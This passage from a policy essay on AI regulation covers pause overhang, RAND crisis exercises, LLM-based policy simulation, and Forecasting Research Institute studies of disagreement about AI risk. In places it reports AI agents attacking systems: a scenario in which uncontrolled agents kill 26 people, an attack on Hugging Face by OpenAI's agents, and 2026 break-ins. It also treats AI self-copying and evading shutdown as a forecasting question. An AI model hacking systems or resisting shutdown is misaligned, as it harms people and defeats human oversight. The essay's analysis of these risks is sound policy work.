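This result assumes that a given improvement in AI is equally risky however fast it happens, which people worried about overhang deny. In the scenario, half the total risk comes from such improvements. If catching up made them 25% more dangerous, the benefit of the early pause would disappear. Progress after the pause is between 35% and 100% faster than it would otherwise have been, so a 25% increase in danger is quite possible. The calculation therefore shows how much more dangerous rapid progress has to be for the overhang argument to work, but doesn't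 refute the argument.

Stored computing power can also weaken an international pause while the pause is still in force. If the trailing country cheats, the leading country has to notice and respond before losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspections therefore have to become faster as the pause goes on.

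A long pause may also be hard to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* suggests that a society that fears a jump when the pause ends might keep extending it, which would make the jump larger. Lifting the limit on computing power in steps would help with both problems. These concerns apply only weakly to a review of a few months before release, since developers can keep training in the meantime. But if they do and the agency is slow, stronger models that the public has never used could pile up awaiting review.

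### Rehearsing a crisis

Researchers can't test these policies in experiments, so they have tried substitutes. Paz recommends simulating regulations before adopting them, mainly because a simulation can reveal side effects and unexpected responses even when it can't predict the outcome. Tabletop exercises are useful for revealing these effects and responses.

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise belongs to a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants usually play senior US national security officials. Each crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants recommend a response in two turns. RAND's Rich Girven reports that the team held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. In one scenario, "Two Moonshots", China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year while an American company claims to have built it already. Over six sessions, participants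 repeatedly wanted credible ways to verify such technical claims.

In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. Participants needed to know who was responsible, and found that they had no good way to shut down particular systems without shutting down many others. They also identified steps that would help regardless of who was behind the attack, such as isolating compromised data centres, and wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

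RAND had no real crisis to check these findings against. Agreement between the groups gives them some support, but Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario between the four runs, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Smith and colleagues say that judging which policies are best will take many more runs of each scenario. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises are good for that, but they can't show how likely a crisis is or whether a policy would have prevented it.

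RAND plans to repeat scenarios with changes such as giving participants the ability to trace an attack quickly. If it assigned the versions at random, it could measure how this ability affects decisions. A similar exercise could help assess the fourth link of the approval chain. Researchers would give half of the groups a clear test result and the other half an ambiguous one, then count how often the groups in each half refused to approve the model. Real officials would face more pressure, so the exercise would probably overestimate their willingness to refuse.

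### Simulating the effects of policies

A computer can compare far more policies than a group of people can. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone can be combined in over two billion ways.

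For each combination it tried, the program had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the remedies were in force. A language model then rated how severe and widespread the harm was in each version. The program gave each combination a score:

score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The costs were the paper's own estimates, and members of the public had rated the remedies. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The program kept the best combinations, mixed them and made small random changes, much as evolution does, until it stopped finding improvements.

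With equal weights, it usually chose one or two remedies. When only the reduction in harm counted, it chose 11 on average, including some that the authors considered unworkable, such as making it illegal to misrepresent facts with AI. A policymaker could compare results under different weights to see how much a decision depends on them.

Barnett and colleagues compared the AI ratings with those of 109 Americans on 18 stories. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for how many people the harm affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are fairly high for average ratings, but individuals disagreed a great deal. In an earlier, larger set of ratings, agreement between people was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect.

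The validation covers only the ratings. In the rewritten stories, people carry out the policy and it reduces the harm to some degree, so the method assumes most of what an evaluator of an approval law needs to find out. The paper states that it measures perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and it presents the method as a way to choose policies for closer study. At $60 to $180 a run, the method is reasonable for that purpose.

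### Scoring the text of a bill

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that scores a bill's relevance to five policy goals: competition, economic resilience, national security, civil and human rights, and safety. The tool divides the bill into 200-word passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts a description of each part of each goal, such as testing requirements or whistleblower protection. The closer the best-matching passage is to the description, the higher the score.

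The tool gave 73 of 91 selected policies their highest score in the expected category, but the team had developed the scoring on the same policies. A better test used 883 other American documents. The tool and two commercial language models classified these in broadly similar proportions, although their classifications often differed on whether a document mainly concerned safety or national security. The team also interviewed 24 experts, who helped improve the categories but found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise.

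The tool seems better than general chatbots at detecting a law's secondary aims. It gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 50 for competition and 39 for economic resilience, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5. But language models of the tool's kind tend to give mid-range scores, which may explain some of the balance between its two scores.

None of these checks compared a score with what a law did after it passed. Carvão and colleagues state that the tool measures relevance, not effectiveness, and that it can't distinguish between provisions that promote, restrict or exempt something. A bill that requires approval for frontier models could therefore score about the same as one that forbids states from requiring it. The tool can help legislators' staff find relevant passages in hundreds of bills, but its scores should not influence votes.

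### Making the chain easier to predict

Congress can rely less on long predictions by choosing measures with shorter causal chains. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, a measure with two links that is worth 41 if it works has about the same expected benefit as one with six links that is worth 100. This favours direct measures such as offline backups for hospitals, even if a working approval system would be worth twice as much.

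An approval law can also be designed to have fewer weak links. Trials with planted abilities would strengthen the third link, and testing models before internal use would strengthen the fifth. The response of foreign rivals is harder to test in advance, but officials can monitor it. The law could require them to estimate, at each review, how soon a comparable model will be available elsewhere. If they estimate two months, a six-month review would delay the model's benefits for longer than it could delay the danger.

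## Whether evidence can settle disagreements about AI's future

Even if officials could predict exactly what an approval law would do, legislators who expect different futures might still disagree about passing it. Two legislators reading about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may disagree about a fact, such as how often agents make such attacks. They may accept the same facts but interpret them differently, if one thinks developers are losing control and the other thinks problems come to light while they are still small. Or they may agree on the facts and what they mean but vote differently, because one cares more about liberty or economic growth and the other about people not yet born.

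### How shared evidence can widen a gap

If a test result is ten times more likely when advanced AI is dangerous than when it is safe, anyone who accepts the result should multiply their odds of danger by ten. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. A worried person who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%. The table continues the calculation for more independent results of the same strength.

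| Results so far | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 71.4% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96.2% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 |

If a strict rule costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100, it is worth having when the probability of danger is above 10%. The worried person favours the rule from the start, and the sceptic opposes it until the third result. Shared evidence eventually brings them to the same policy, but they need a lot of it, and five studies of the same AI model would not count as five independent results.

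They can move further apart if they disagree about what the evidence indicates. Suppose the sceptic thinks an early, minor incident is twice as likely if AI is manageable as if it is not, because manageable technologies produce warning signs. The same incident lowers the sceptic's estimate to 0.05% and raises the worried person's to 71%. The worried person's odds rise from 250 times the sceptic's to 5,000 times, although both have reasoned correctly from what they believe.

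### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would reduce disagreement about AI risk. The study followed up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the study's results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and a later journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

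The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and held video calls that paired a sceptic with a worried participant. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

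| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Probability of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Probability of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

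Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were close. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has.

Sceptics also tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group listed what would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance of happening, the first implies about a 3% probability of extinction and the second about 97%. A study of any single item won't do much to reconcile people who start from different lists.

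A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* suggested that the group worried about AI risk relies on long arguments because it is predicting something unprecedented. Another reader agreed but replied that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records. Those records are a weaker reason to defer to superforecasters than they seemed in 2023, because superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress badly, and accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with views on extinction.

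### Looking for a question that would change minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They made forecasts on the best of these, including how each answer would change their estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%:

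- if an evaluator finds these abilities, the worried participant goes to 30.5% and the sceptic to 0.22%, a gap of about 30 points
- if none does by the end of 2030, the worried participant goes to 19.4% and the sceptic stays at about 0.2%, a gap of about 19 points

Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance that an evaluator finds the abilities. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap. Their figure apparently differs because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Either way, answering the best question they found should leave nearly all of the disagreement in place, and it would bring this pair closer only if no evaluator found the abilities.

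Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. Anyone who expected to be persuaded would already have changed their estimate.

Participants also disagreed about what events would mean. Some of the worried group said that a positive finding from METR would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators could catch such abilities in time. The worried group also considered a scenario with two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was below their original 25%. One participant said 90% and another 6%. If people on the same side disagree this much about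 what a disaster would mean, we shouldn't expect one to unite Congress.

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

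One question, whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed, is directly relevant to the MONITOR Act. The worried group gave this an 80% chance by 2030 and the sceptics 10%, but the median member of each group said it would not change their estimate of catastrophe. They may still have thought testing was useful, because Congress might pass a testing law only after AI had become more alarming. Respondents also spent only about ten minutes on each answer. The worried group did expect a broader set of rules to matter. Their median estimate of catastrophe was 18% if the government adopted at least five of twelve proposed policies, and 28% if it didn't.

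### The mathematics question comes true

Most of these questions stay open until 2030, but the answer to one is already yes. That question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

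In 2023 the sceptics gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and the worried group gave it 10%, so the sceptics were closer. But the answer could not settle much of the disagreement. The median sceptic had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.10%, or 0.12% if this happened, and the median worried participant had expected to be slightly less worried if it did.

The METR question is about three abilities combined. In the break-ins of 2026, agents hacked into other organisations' systems, but this did not show that they could also copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

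### What a larger panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, tracks the opinions of many more people. Its second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), received responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Just over half of the computer scientists on the panel are professors, according to LEAP.

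Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in experts' forecasts into two parts of roughly equal size. One is each expert's own uncertainty, and the other is disagreement between experts. To see what an equal split looks like, take two experts who expect some milestone in 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years:

total variance = own uncertainty + disagreement = 10² + 10² = 200

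If they talked until both settled on 2050 but remained as unsure as before, the variance would fall only to 100. So a government that got every expert to agree would still face about half of its original uncertainty.

In that second survey, from August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. The Navier–Stokes solution came roughly a year after the survey.

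The event's early date is evidence about which forecasters to trust, though it doesn't make a 60% forecast for 2040 wrong. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% in the first year. The optimistic quarter's 81% means 10.5%, and the pessimistic quarter's 30% means 2.4%. Someone who began by trusting the two quarters equally should now give the optimists about 82% of that trust. This applies to forecasts about AI in mathematics, and the 2023 study gives little reason to think it carries over to forecasts of catastrophe.

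The panel had begun to revise its views before September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists rated its importance on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

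| Average forecast | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, but the gap between experts and the public grew. Most people (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

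The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To meet the survey's demanding standard for AGI, a system had to outperform a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

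Near-term forecasts already looked too cautious. Experts in a survey predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What rival forecasters agree on

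Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors expect AI to transform the world within a decade or so, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take much longer. In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the two sets of authors together to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

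They agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top humans can do, and that it would stop being normal if such "strong AGI" arrived within a decade. On policy, they agree that:

- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems
- developers should have to disclose their safety measures, with regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers
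- governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing
- very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it

The list is valuable because the people who wrote it disagree so much about other questions. But there were only six of them, and none shares Casado's view that governments should mostly hold back. The list also omits the most contested measures, including approval before release.

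Their shared forecasts have done less well. All of them expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to make scientific discoveries independently. AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 make the last part look badly wrong. But since both sides made the forecast, we can't use its failure to decide which of them to trust about the 2030s. We need questions on which they disagree, and the authors say they are working on some.

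### Who changed their mind in 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast most publicly. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Others apparently also thought rapid progress was possible. According to the headline of a Defense One article that month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), experts said superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

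The computer scientist Cal Newport did not change his view after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Two days later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) maintained that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and called the idea that AI will design its own successors a futurist trope dating from the 1960s.

Others partly changed their views. Kapoor and Narayanan came to take loss-of-control incidents more seriously but kept their general view. In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. By the time of the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its median dates for strong AGI to between 2030 and 2035. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that events in mid-2026 were moving about 70–90% as fast as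 the *AI 2027* scenario. The philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction of AI from its speed and scale. His *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) argues that sceptics should not dismiss the superintelligence view, which would be enormously important if true.

Patel and Narayanan show how people can draw different conclusions from the same year's events. Patel thinks progress in AI research will be sudden, as it was in mathematics. Narayanan compares AI research with software engineering, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan adds that science as a whole can slow down even as each scientist produces more, partly because researchers who use the same AI models may end up with similar ideas.

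I expect the comparison with mathematics to fit best where a computer can check the answer. This is true of much AI research, because a developer can measure whether a new method trains a better model, but choosing what to study is harder to check. So neither comparison settles the disagreement, and the best evidence would be a direct measure of how fast AI research is speeding up.

### When people want different things

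People who agree on every fact can still disagree about a policy because their values differ. Suppose everyone accepts that a law would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but cause 10 million deaths by delaying medical advances. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the law would save 8 million lives in expectation, so someone who counts only them should oppose it. Someone who also counts 100 billion future people should support it, because the expected number of lives saved rises to 108 million. A third person may reject the law in either case because it lets officials decide what others may publish.

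Public deliberation can help with choices like this. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge, who spent several weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence and arguments about abortion. A large majority recommended changing the constitutional ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The assembly turned a dispute that politicians had avoided into a specific proposal, though nobody knows how the referendum would have gone without it.

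The mix of people in a discussion strongly affects its outcome. In 2005, Sunstein and two colleagues arranged discussions among liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and separately among conservatives in Colorado Springs. On climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, the views within each group became more extreme and more alike, and the liberals and conservatives disagreed more than before. An AI assembly would therefore need members with different views and briefings from both worried and sceptical experts.

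A citizens' assembly should also be given a question its members can answer. They can say how many months of delay they would accept for a given cut in risk, first if the worried experts are right and then if the sceptics are. The assembly shouldn't be asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because ninety-nine people can't work that out in a few weekends. Legislators would still have to represent future generations, who can't take part.

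### Laws that don't need a shared forecast

People can support the same law for different reasons. *AI is not normal technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may be right, because a dangerous technology makes strong defences even more important. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Sceptics about extinction may also fear smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert a 62% chance, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

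Disclosure, audits and government expertise are the easiest measures to agree on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found similar overlap when it compared the assumptions behind five US proposals. These measures impose so little burden that people with very different fears can accept them, but for the same reason they may be too weak if the worried side is right.

Disagreement about probabilities can make it easier to agree on costlier measures. The MONITOR Act would impose its costs from the start, but Congress could instead require approval only after an independent evaluator found the three abilities in the METR question. If the approval requirement cost $3.5 billion a year, sceptics who gave that finding a 1% chance would put the expected cost at about $35 million a year. The worried group, who gave it a 25% chance, would get a law that took effect in many of the futures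 they fear. Some sceptics might support the requirement by then anyway, because the median sceptic expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 1% after such a finding, ten times the original estimate.

The deal fails if the finding comes after the harm, or if the two sides argue about whether it has happened. AI research that no longer needs people would be an earlier trigger that both sides care about. *AI 2027* predicts that it will start an explosion in capabilities. Narayanan doubts that, but calls a fully automated loop of self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power.

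Congress would have to define this trigger by how much faster research is progressing, not by how much code AI writes, because Narayanan expects AI to write more code without research speeding up. Congress would also have to set the threshold soon, because it will be much harder to negotiate once everyone knows which companies have crossed it. By autumn 2026, one indicator at Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.97 times.
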